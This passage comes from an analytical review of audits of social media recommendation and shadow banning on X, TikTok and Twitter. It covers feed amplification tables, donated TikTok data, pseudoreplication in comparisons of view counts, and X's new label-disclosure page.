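| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| By authors with many followers | 64.5% | +3.4%* | −11.0% | +38.4% |

The algorithm showed both groups more right-leaning posts, which looks more like a general tilt than an attempt to match each viewer's politics. The effect is easy to overstate, since a 23.3% increase only takes right-leaning posts from 14.9% of the feed to about 18.4%. Gauthier and colleagues' 2023 trial with real users found a shift in the same direction.

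In the last row of the table, "many followers" means more followers than the median author in the sample. These authors took up a larger share of the For You feed than of the Following feed for right-leaning personas, and a smaller share for left-leaning ones. The two effects nearly cancel, so an auditor who looked only at the average would conclude that For You treated large and small accounts alike.

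The chronological feed is a weak point in this design. Each new account chose whom to follow from X's own page of suggestions, so X influenced the baseline from the first day. Lum and Lazovich's objection to chronological baselines applies fully here, because these accounts had no friends or favourite newspapers from before they joined. The table shows what For You adds to a list of followed accounts that X had already influenced.

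Morosini and colleagues hold constant only the rule for how an account behaves. Two accounts with the same persona see different posts, so they like different things and their feeds drift apart. This is fine for studying how X responds to a certain type of person, and it allows a cleaner test than the comparison of feeds. The researchers changed one detail in the profiles of some accounts (the declared age, the gender suggested by the name or the location suggested by the internet address) and kept the persona's instructions the same. Any systematic difference must then come from X's response to that detail.

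On average, these details had very little effect. Two of the 18 average effects passed the usual test for significance, and neither survived a correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects passed, when chance alone would produce about 13. Tests of all the personas together suggested that X responds to these details differently for different kinds of user. The researchers treat the individual effects as exploratory because each group had only 20 accounts.

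### The posts that real users of X reply to

Real users pose a different difficulty because their behaviour is not consistent. In a study of 715 Americans on X, published in PNAS in August 2026, Epstein and colleagues found that people tend to follow accounts that share their values, while the algorithm promotes posts that don't. Participants described their own values in a survey. A positive rank correlation means that the posts tended to express the values a person cares about, and a negative one means the opposite.

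The study's main contribution to the present question is a comparison with what participants did in the 24 hours after the researchers collected their feeds:

| Correlation with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

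People liked and reposted what they agreed with, but they often replied to argue, especially Democrats. Replies were only 6.8% of reactions, but under X's 2023 weights a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. If the other 93.2% were all likes and the predictions matched actual behaviour, replies would make up about two thirds of the total score (6.8 × 27 = 184, against 93). The researchers suggest a loop in which Democrats reply to posts that annoy them, the algorithm treats the replies as a sign of interest, and it shows them more such posts.

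The loop is plausible, but the study doesn't establish it. The data on participants' own behaviour cover 961 reactions by 149 people. If the 6.8% refers to those reactions, the figures for replies depend on about 65 of them. Epstein told Gault (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, that the study was observational and that the reason for the party difference was unknown. X could have more right-wing content, or Democrats could be more inclined to reply to posts they dislike.

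If the loop exists, it is hard to say whether the algorithm pushed the annoying posts or the users chose them, because the users did reply and the platform decided to give replies so much weight. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli and colleagues draw a related distinction between revealed preferences, shown by what people do, and stated preferences, which are what people say they want. Twitter's ranking served revealed preferences much better, particularly for political tweets. An audit that holds "user choice" constant has to specify which kind of preference it means.

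### Donated TikTok histories

European data protection law lets people request the records a company holds on them. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* uses such records, donated by 347 TikTok users, to study how much of a feed follows from what the user has already done. Vombatkere and colleagues analysed the first 1,000 recommended videos of the 220 users who had that many.

They labelled a video "exploit" if it had at least one link to the user's earlier activity, and "explore" if it had none. For example, a video was linked if it was by the same creator as one of the previous 50 videos, or if it shared a hashtag with a recent video that the user had liked or watched to the end. The researchers chose seven such rules from a longer list, preferring those that rarely linked videos by chance.

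Just over half of the videos counted as linked. Some links are coincidences, so the researchers also shuffled the videos among users, leaving each at its original position in the sequence, and found that the rules still labelled 20% as linked. They concluded that TikTok was acting on users' interests in 30–50% of the videos. A rough correction falls within that range. If a share s of videos are truly linked and the rules mislabel 20% of the rest, then

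0.5 = s + 0.2 × (1 − s)

which gives s = 0.375.

That leaves well over half of the feed unexplained by earlier behaviour, but this is not the share that TikTok "pushed" on people, because a video can suit a user without sharing a hashtag with anything they've watched. For instance, people with similar histories may have enjoyed it. The estimate also covers a viewer's whole feed, so a creator can't conclude that 37.5% of a particular video's views came from matching it to viewers' interests.

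The same study compared the quarter of users who had the most linked videos with the quarter who had the fewest. The first group had liked 14% of their videos, and the second group 3%. The first group got 30% of their videos from creators they followed, and the second group 2%. The researchers concluded that liking and following drive personalisation most. But several of the rules for labelling a video as linked use the user's likes and follows, so part of the result comes from the method. Someone who likes many videos will have more linked videos even if TikTok ignores likes.

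Donated records show behaviour that researchers might not think to program into automated accounts. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*, which first described the records, found that users liked a larger share of videos from people they followed than from strangers. Franziska Roesner, one of the researchers, told UW News (2024) that people were less likely to finish the videos from people they followed. Her team guessed that viewers were supporting friends whose videos didn't much interest them. A follower may therefore like a new video early without finishing it, which could help or hurt the video depending on how TikTok weighs likes against completion.

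Roesner also said that the donated data were too incomplete to answer all the team's questions. For estimating the algorithm's effect, the most serious omission is the videos that TikTok considered but didn't show. Without them, nobody can compare the actual feed with an alternative one.

Equal likes don't guarantee equal behaviour either. *TikTok and Eating Disorders* describes an analysis by Griffiths and colleagues of more than a million videos from donated data. TikTok delivered more dieting, exercise and pro-eating-disorder videos to users with eating disorders, regardless of their likes. The algorithm may have gone beyond what users had asked for, or it may have responded to other behaviour, such as lingering on a dieting video without liking it.

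### Scripted users are not people

Baumann and colleagues accept that their bots, which liked and rewatched every matching video, come nowhere near replicating real users. The way a bot is scripted also affects the result. Vombatkere and colleagues ran five bots that liked, followed and skipped at random, and classed 31% of those bots' videos as linked to earlier behaviour, compared with just over half for the real users who donated their data. Baumann and colleagues' gaming bots got a feed that was two thirds gaming. The two studies measured different things, but a real person with some firm interests and some idle moments probably falls between the two kinds of bot.

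Hosseinmardi and colleagues copied real people's histories, including how long they watched, although they halved the viewing times and compressed months of use into two or three days. Morosini and colleagues argue that an audit doesn't need to imitate a person faithfully, as long as the simulated behaviour follows the same rule in every group and is realistic enough for the platform to personalise the feed. If GPT-4o likes political posts too often, it does so for accounts with young and old profiles alike, so the error disappears when the results for one group are subtracted from those for the other.

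This reply works only if the error is the same size in both groups. Suppose X shows slightly more political posts to the accounts with an older profile. GPT-4o then has more chances to like them too often, X shows those accounts still more, and the gap between the groups grows larger than it would be for real people. The reply is also weaker for the comparison between For You and Following, since the excess likes may change one feed much more than the other. Morosini and colleagues concede that the model's behaviour may affect the size of those amplification figures.

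### Results that expire

Feeds also change from month to month. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat earlier test-account studies, more than three years after the main one. This took five months and about nine person-months of work because TikTok's website had changed and the old code no longer ran. The main earlier study found that following a creator changed the feed most, but in January and February 2025, watching a video for longer, or more than once, had the strongest effect.

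This may not mean that TikTok changed how it treats follows. When the researchers requested their bots' data from TikTok, it appeared that the platform hadn't taken the bots' likes and follows into account in some tests. Following also didn't seem to work on the website, even for ordinary accounts. Baumann and colleagues' bots used a web browser too, so their rewatching may have had most of the effect. Mosnar and colleagues could also get completely different findings from the same data by choosing another measure of how much two feeds differ.

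When they reran some tests soon afterwards with new accounts, they found no significant differences, so test accounts can give stable results over a few weeks. They recommend repeating audits regularly, on several platforms and with more realistic users, and have published their code to help others do so. Ibrahim and colleagues came closest to doing this on TikTok. They used new accounts every week for half a year in three states, and found the Republican skew in all three. They had to stop after 11 November 2024 because TikTok had stepped up its bot detection. By then, only 323 of their 567 runs had succeeded.

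A platform can change its feed in response to a study as well. According to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese news report, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said X had adjusted its algorithm and cut recommendations of anger-provoking posts by an order of magnitude. The report gives no data, and X had made no formal statement. Platform changes also limit what Hosseinmardi and colleagues can show. YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019 and outsiders can't rebuild the old system, so their result can't refute claims about what it did before then.

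### From a viewer's feed to one post's reach

Audits that use test accounts as viewers are least useful to an author who wants to know why one post spread, because a typical post reaches only a tiny fraction of users. Suppose a platform with 100 million users shows a post to 50,000 of them. If Morosini and colleagues' 1,120 accounts were typical users, the post would reach 0.56 of them on average (1,120 × 0.0005). Most posts of that size would reach none of the accounts, and the rest would give no usable comparison between the two feeds.

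Audits therefore report on kinds of post, and even these figures depend on which users the test accounts imitate. Amplification of toxic posts was 80.3% for left-leaning personas and −4.0% for right-leaning ones. If the two groups saw equal shares of toxic posts in the Following feed, average amplification would be about 38% for an evenly split audience but about 13% for one that was 80% right-leaning. Morosini and colleagues propose using hundreds of personas instead of 14, which would make it easier to match a real audience. Tracking a single ordinary post would take far more accounts than that.

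## Whether public view counts can show hidden suppression

A shadow ban is a reduction in visibility that a platform makes without notice. Few test accounts see any given post, so an author who suspects a shadow ban usually has only public numbers as evidence. People who allege one tend to compare view counts, either their own from month to month or those of two sides in a political dispute. If one side gets far fewer views, they conclude that the platform is suppressing it.

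Platforms do sometimes hide people, but public view counts can be misleading evidence of it. The Markup's *Shadow Bans, Dopamine Hits, and Viral Videos* describes leaked documents in which TikTok told moderators to keep creators with "abnormal body shape" or "too many wrinkles" out of the For You feed. TikTok replied that the rules were meant to prevent bullying and no longer applied. In May 2020, after the killing of George Floyd, a fault made posts tagged #BlackLivesMatter appear to have no views. Many users assumed censorship, but TikTok said that only the display was wrong and that the posts had received billions of views.

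Tech Policy Press' *Shadowbanning* describes a survey in which nearly one in ten American social media users believed that a platform had shadow banned them. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (Ibrahim and Girmay, 2026), which cites the same survey, reports that the most common evidence was a drop in engagement (44%), followed by viewing their account from another one (42%).

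### Hashtag totals on TikTok and Instagram

The best-known comparison of this kind is the Network Contagion Research Institute's *A Tik-Tok-ing Timebomb* (2023). The institute, an American group that studies online threats, counted the posts under 60 hashtags on TikTok and Instagram. It borrowed the method from TikTok, which had used it to rebut accusations of anti-Israel bias. Based on the platforms' user numbers, the institute expected Instagram to have 1.5 to 2 posts for every one on TikTok.

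| Subject of the hashtags | Instagram posts per TikTok post |
|---|---|
| Pop culture | about 2 |
| US politics | more than 2 |
| Support for Israel | 6.2 |
| Support for Ukraine | 8.5 |
| Uyghurs | 11.1 |
| Taiwan | 15.3 |
| Tibet | 37.7 |

By contrast, hashtags supporting Kashmiri independence had over 600 times as many posts on TikTok. The institute concluded there was a "strong possibility" that TikTok promotes or demotes content according to the Chinese government's interests.

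These are numbers of posts, not views. A platform that shadow bans a post leaves it up but shows it to fewer people, so the post still counts toward the hashtag's total. The total could fall if TikTok deleted posts or if discouraged creators stopped making them, but it would also be low if users cared less about the subject. Reason's *The Big Flaws in That Study Suggesting That China Manipulates TikTok Topics* quotes TikTok as saying that #standwithIsrael had fewer videos than #freePalestine but 68% more views per video in the United States.

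Paul Matzko made two other objections in a 2024 reply for the Cato Institute. The Network Contagion Research Institute had counted every post since each platform began, which gave Instagram, launched in 2010, about seven more years of posts than TikTok, whose international version launched in 2017. TikTok's users are also younger than Instagram's. Matzko's example was Tibet, because American interest in it peaked in April 2008 and December 2016, before TikTok's international launch, and had generally declined.

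A rough calculation shows how much of the gap the platforms' difference in age could explain. Suppose that Instagram gained two Tibet posts for every one on TikTok while both platforms existed. To reach a ratio of 37.7, Instagram would need nearly 18 times as many Tibet posts from before TikTok's launch as from after it. If TikTok's younger users were also only a third as likely to post about Tibet, Instagram would still need about five times as many. Those earlier posts can't date from the 2008 peak in interest, since Instagram didn't exist yet. Declining interest is an even weaker explanation for the Uyghur figure, because most Western attention to the Uyghurs came after 2017.

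Matzko's objections therefore show that the ratios don't prove suppression, which is all Matzko claimed, but they aren't enough to explain the ratios. Reason also reports a better test of the method, which is how much the ratio varies for hashtags unrelated to China. Instagram had 19.4 #Potus posts for every one on TikTok, 6.8 for #ProLife and only 0.6 for #Trump2024. If a ratio of 15.3 is evidence that TikTok suppresses posts about Taiwan, a ratio of 19.4 should be evidence that it suppresses #Potus posts. Ratios vary more for single hashtags than for groups of them, so a fair test would compare the China groups with many other groups of the same size.

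Researchers can no longer run that test on the original data source because TikTok disabled its hashtag counts after the 2023 study, according to a follow-up report by the Network Contagion Research Institute. The institute instead used test accounts that imitated 16-year-old Americans.

### The same videos, counted two ways

Ibrahim and Girmay tested the comparison of views directly. They sorted 67 political TikTok accounts into opposing sides on three topics: US immigration enforcement, Donald Trump, and Israel and Palestine. The accounts had between about 2,500 and 22 million followers, with a range of sizes on each side. From 3 to 28 April 2026, the researchers recorded the plays, likes, comments, shares and saves of each account's recent videos every hour, for a total of 556,946 readings of 2,753 videos. They used the votes of three language models to identify 940 videos about the topics.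 For the main analysis, they assigned each video to its account's side.

The study measured reach as plays per 1,000 followers. When all the hourly readings were pooled, pro-Israel accounts had more reach than pro-Palestinian ones, with a p-value of 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁴⁷. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference, and researchers usually treat anything under 0.05 as significant. In the Trump comparison, the p-value was too small for the software to represent. Taken alone, these results would look like overwhelming evidence that TikTok suppresses pro-Palestinian and anti-Trump content.

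The researchers then reduced each account to one number. They took the highest reach they had observed for each of its videos on the topic, and used the median of those. To compare the two sides, they used Cliff's delta:

δ = share of pairs where side A's account has more reach − share where side B's has more

δ compares pairs of accounts, one from each side. It is 1 if every account on side A ranks above every account on side B, and 0 if the two sides rank higher equally often. The 17 pro-Trump and 14 anti-Trump accounts make 238 pairs. The pro-Trump account ranked higher in about 129 and the anti-Trump account in about 109, so δ was 0.08. For Israel and Palestine, with 25 accounts, it was 0.06. The p-values were 0.71 and 0.81, so chance alone would often produce gaps like these. Immigration had only 11 accounts with 21 relevant videos, too few to support a conclusion.

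### Pseudoreplication

The main error in the pooled analysis is pseudoreplication, which means counting repeated measurements of one thing as if each came from a different thing. Someone who measures one Dutch person's height and one Italian person's height ten thousand times each will know both heights very precisely, but will know almost nothing about how the heights of Dutch and Italian people compare.

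TikTok's counters behave much like this, because a video's play count at noon is nearly the same as at 11 a.m. Ibrahim and Girmay found an intraclass correlation of 0.98, meaning that 98% of the variation in reach was between videos and only 2% between readings of the same video. The design effect converts this into the amount by which the number of readings exaggerates the information in them:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

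Here m is the number of readings per video and ρ is the intraclass correlation. The 940 relevant videos had 173,050 readings, about 184 each, so the design effect is 1 + 183 × 0.98, or about 180. Dividing 173,050 by 180 gives the equivalent of about 960 independent readings, roughly one per video. Even those aren't fully independent, because several videos often come from one account.

The distance of a gap from zero, measured in standard errors, grows with the square root of the number of observations. The pooled test for Israel and Palestine used 90,174 readings, about 3,600 times the number of accounts. If the analyst treated every reading as a separate account, an unremarkable gap of half a standard error at the account level would become a gap of about 30 standard errors.

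Ibrahim and Girmay checked this by randomly reassigning the accounts to the two sides 3,000 times, which removes any real connection between politics and reach, and recording how often each test still found a significant gap. A sound test should find one about 5% of the time. The account-level test found one 4% of the time, and the pooled test 95% of the time. The pooled test found so many because each shuffle puts a few unusually successful accounts on one side by chance, and the test treats their thousands of readings as independent evidence.

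Pseudoreplication doesn't explain everything, though. The researchers describe the size of the gap as essentially the same for each unit of analysis, but for Trump it was 0.08 when comparing accounts and 0.40 when comparing videos. This is probably because accounts contributed between 1 and 164 videos each, so the most prolific ones dominate the comparison of videos. Both figures can be correct, since the first reflects how a typical account fares and the second how a typical video does.

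Pro-Trump videos got about 2.3 times as many plays as anti-Trump ones in a model of individual videos that accounted for follower count, video age and the grouping of videos by account. The p-value was 0.22 with a method suited to small numbers of accounts, so the difference could easily be due to chance. But the estimated difference is not small, and the data are too limited to rule out a real one.

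Researchers make milder versions of the same mistake. Ibrahim and Girmay's example from a journal is a study by Yarchi and Boxman-Shabtai (2025), which compared 318 TikTok videos about the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. Its tests treated each video as independent, although the average follower counts on the two sides differed about tenfold. The study didn't allege a shadow ban. It found that pro-Palestinian videos got more likes, comments and shares, and it allowed for followers in its regressions. Treating the videos as independent did little harm if few accounts appeared more than once in the sample.

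### Followers, video age and language

Reach per follower looks like a fair way to compare accounts of different sizes, but it is fair only if plays rise in proportion to followers. They usually rise more slowly. If

plays = c × followers^b

then plays per follower are c × followers^(b − 1), which falls as an account grows whenever b is below 1. Among the accounts posting about Trump, Ibrahim and Girmay estimated b at 0.73. Here are two invented accounts that follow that rule exactly, on a platform that suppresses nobody:

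| | Smaller account | Larger account |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Plays per video | 20,000 | 107,000 |
| Plays per 1,000 followers | 200 | 107 |

The larger account has ten times the followers but only about 5.4 (10^0.73) times the plays, so its reach per follower is 46% lower. Its owner could easily mistake that for a penalty. Many creators must see something similar as they grow, because their plays increase more slowly than their followers.

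The problem was worse for Israel and Palestine, where b was near zero. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israel one. If plays didn't depend on followers at all, this difference alone would make the pro-Palestinian account's reach per follower 72% lower.

The obvious remedy is to compare each account's plays with the number expected for its size, but suppression can distort the estimate of that number. If TikTok suppressed the side with the larger accounts, plays would rise less with followers, and a curve fitted to both sides together would make the suppressed accounts look normal. Ibrahim and Girmay's model of individual videos reduces this problem by estimating the effects of followers and side at the same time. Their main account-level test still uses plays per follower, so its result of almost no gap between the sides doesn't by itself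 show that accounts of equal size got similar numbers of plays.

The pro-Israel videos were also much older when the researchers first recorded them, with a median age of 128 hours, compared with less than one hour for the pro-Palestinian videos. Pooling the hourly readings therefore compared videos that had already collected most of their plays with videos that were just starting. The researchers again found no significant gap between accounts when they used only videos first seen within 24 hours of posting, although this left a small sample.

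Language is harder to account for, because the pro-Palestinian accounts posted mostly in Arabic and the pro-Israel accounts almost never did. The two sides were therefore addressing different audiences. In English-language videos alone, δ was −0.21, slightly in favour of the pro-Palestinian accounts (p = 0.42).

Ibrahim and Girmay treat language as a confounder, but it could also be a mediator. Suppose TikTok's moderation software flags harmless Arabic videos more often than harmless English ones and shows them to fewer people. Pro-Palestinian accounts would then lose views because of a platform decision, and a comparison of only English videos would miss it. Holding language constant makes sense for testing whether TikTok penalises an opinion, but not for testing whether it penalises one side through the language that side uses.

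### What the missing gap leaves open

Finding no significant gap is evidence only against gaps the study could have detected. Ibrahim and Girmay give 95% confidence intervals for δ of −0.34 to 0.49 for Trump and −0.41 to 0.51 for Israel and Palestine, which rule out effects larger than about 0.5. At 0.5, accounts on one side would have the higher value in 75% of the pairs. The study had only a 63–70% chance of detecting an effect that large, and a 76–89% chance at 0.6.

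To translate δ into plays, suppose the natural logarithm of accounts' reach per follower follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the platform then halved the plays of every video on one side, δ would be only about 0.26, well inside both intervals. A δ of 0.5 would require a cut of about three quarters. The assumed standard deviation is a guess, but the study does not rule out a penalty that creators would consider severe.

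Demotion of single posts could also go unnoticed because it can leave an account's median play count unchanged. If an account's five videos have 9,000, 7,000, 5,000, 4,000 and 3,000 plays, the median is 5,000. It would still be 5,000 if the platform had buried the fourth video so that it got only 100 plays. The median account in the study also had five relevant videos on a topic. The model of individual videos is better suited to finding such demotion, but its estimates were imprecise. For Israel and Palestine, they were compatible with pro-Israel videos getting anywhere from about half to about five times as many plays as pro-Palestinian ones.

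Even a precisely measured gap in plays would not show how much of it came from the ranking and how much from the audience. The researchers found one large difference, in reactions per view, which were higher for anti-Trump (δ = −0.51) and pro-Palestinian videos (δ = −0.64). The gap appeared in likes, shares and especially saves, but hardly at all in comments. It was larger in English-language videos about Israel and Palestine (δ = −0.76). Ibrahim and Girmay think these accounts have more committed audiences, and that this explains the supposed shadow ban better than suppression does.

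That is plausible, but suppression can also raise reactions per view. If 1,000 followers and 4,000 strangers watch a video, and 15% of the followers and 5% of the strangers like it, it gets 350 likes from 5,000 plays, or 7%. If the platform shows it to the same followers but only 1,000 strangers, it gets 200 likes from 2,000 plays, or 10%. The researchers acknowledge that high engagement doesn't rule out suppression, and that only the platform's logs could separate demotion from audience behaviour.

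### A protocol for comparing views

Ibrahim and Girmay chose their main analysis before running any tests. To see how much this mattered, they also tried 24 defensible combinations of unit, outcome and language. Nineteen gave a significant result, not all in the same direction. All the analyses of pooled hourly readings were significant, compared with half of those at the account level, where the differences were significant for reactions per view but not for reach. An analyst who picked one combination after seeing the results could therefore have reported a significant difference in either direction, or none.

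They recommend five steps for anyone making such comparisons:

1. Analyse the data at the level of the independent unit, and report the design effect and the effective sample size before any pooled test.
2. State what that unit is. It is the account if the researchers chose accounts and assigned sides to them. If the platform may be acting on individual posts, use a model that takes account of which posts come from the same account.
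3. Allow for account size, video age, language and region before attributing a gap to politics.
4. Register the planned analyses in advance, and publish the results of all the reasonable alternatives.
5. Report how large an effect the study could have detected, present the result as a limit on the effect's size, and reserve causal claims for randomised experiments on the platform.

In *Revealing The Secret Power*, Galeazzi, Paudel and colleagues (2024) looked for reduced visibility in more than 40 million tweets about the war in Ukraine and the 2024 US election. They gave each tweet a score that adjusts its views for the author's popularity. Donald Trump's median score was about four times Kamala Harris's, and the Kyiv Independent's was about twelve times that of the Russian state outlet RT. Each comparison has only one account on each side, so any difference between the two accounts could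 explain the gap, however many tweets they posted. When the researchers compared whole communities, they found no systematic penalty for any of them.

Galeazzi and colleagues' result on links is stronger because it covers many accounts. The median score of tweets with links to other websites was about an eighth of that of tweets without links in the Ukraine data, and a quarter in the election data, regardless of the source's politics or reliability. X may have a rule against links, but an ordinary engagement ranking could have a similar effect, because readers who follow a link may leave before liking or replying. Galeazzi and colleagues argue that the algorithm is the likely cause, but accept that they can't establish this without access to it. Comparing posts by the same author would be a stronger test.

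### Testing accounts one at a time

Some restrictions are visible without any comparison of views. If a search for an account's exact name doesn't return the account, its visibility is lower than it should be, whatever its follower count or language. Le Merrer, Morgan and Trédan (2020), in *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning*, used this approach on more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles in April 2020. Their software checked for three restrictions:

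- Twitter never suggested the account when someone typed its name or mentioned it.
- Twitter left the account out of search results altogether.
- Twitter replaced the account's tweets in a conversation with a notice that they were unavailable.

They counted an account as banned if it had at least one of these restrictions. They started from four groups of accounts and followed each account's replies and retweets to find other accounts. Around randomly chosen accounts, 2.3% of profiles had a restriction, compared with 2.0% around suspected bots, 0.7% around celebrities and 0.5% around members of the French parliament. The mildest restriction, being left out of suggestions, was by far the most common.

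Twitter had denied shadow banning and blamed some problems on bugs. Le Merrer and colleagues reasoned that random bugs would affect about the same share of accounts everywhere, but they found that restricted accounts were clustered. In one network of 703 accounts, 45% had a restriction. An account that interacted with a restricted one had a 9.3% chance of being restricted, about four times the average. They concluded that random bugs were an unlikely explanation.

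Their result doesn't show why Twitter restricted these accounts. A rule against spam would produce clusters, since spammers often retweet one another, and so would a bug that affected only accounts with some shared feature. Ibrahim and Girmay cite the study as showing that much of the public evidence for shadow bans doesn't hold up under careful measurement. This is misleading because Le Merrer and colleagues found real restrictions and disputed Twitter's explanation for them.

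Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes (2023), in *Silenced on social media*, repeatedly tested a sample of about 25,000 American accounts and found that shadow bans were rare. Accounts that behaved like bots were more likely to be shadow banned, and verified accounts were less likely. Accounts that posted offensive or political tweets were more likely to have their replies pushed down, so that readers had to click to see them.

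*An audit of Twitter's shadowban sanctions in the United States* (Jaidka, Mukerjee and Lelkes, 2021), an earlier version of the work, reports that 6.2% of 41,092 accounts were restricted at least once in six rounds of testing over a year. This is higher than the 2.3% in the French study, perhaps because repeated tests catch temporary restrictions and because the researchers also counted demoted replies. After adjusting for incivility, bot-like behaviour and network size, Jaidka and colleagues found little evidence that Twitter restricted right-wing accounts more than others. This result compares similar accounts, so one side could still have had more restrictions in total.

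These results also go out of date quickly. *Are shadowbans effective in checking the spread of misinformation?*, a poster by Jaidka, Churina and colleagues on the continuing project, reports that hashtags such as #Pride and #BLM were associated with bans in 2020 but not in 2021. The team ran the tests on the website shadowban.eu, which has since closed, according to *Shadowbanning Is Big Tech’s Big Problem*.

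Account tests can detect an account that search results leave out, but not one whose posts the ranking places 200th in everybody's For You feed. This limitation matters more as recommended feeds grow. The tests also don't measure how many views a restriction takes away. View counts include the effect of every restriction, but that effect can't be separated from anything else that lowers views.

### What X lets users check

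X has some of the missing information and has begun to share it. In September 2023, Fortune (2023) described a preview of notices telling users that X had labelled their account, which could keep their posts out of the For You and Following timelines, trends and search results. The release of August 2026 went further. Hutchinson quotes X's stated aim of letting people find out for themselves "whether a platform is limiting their reach".

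The new page, Under the Hood, is in the app's settings. According to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, users who have posted at least ten times in the past month can download a file that shows whether X applied any labels to their account or posts during the last calendar month. X first gave access to a small group of testers. Roboin Blog (2026) reports that its writer had no access at the launch but did by 31 August, and notes that X refers to labels in its announcement and avoids the word "shadowban".

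Onyx Digital's *Demoted, but not labelled* describes a part of the published code that decides whether a reply is coordinated spam and whether to attach a label that can limit the reply's reach. Someone whose replies suddenly stop getting views can now look for such a label instead of inferring one from the drop.

Ordinary ranking can place posts low in people's feeds without any label, so the algorithm may have reduced an account's reach even if its file contains no labels. The file's totals cover the whole month, so they can't show how many views a labelled post lost.

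It could still improve the comparison of political sides if researchers asked users to donate their files and compared the share of accounts with labels on each side. This would avoid the problems of followers, video age and repeated readings. If 6% of accounts on one side had a label and 12% on the other, about 360 files from each side would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Typical donors would be hard to find, because people who already suspect a shadow ban are the most likely to volunteer.
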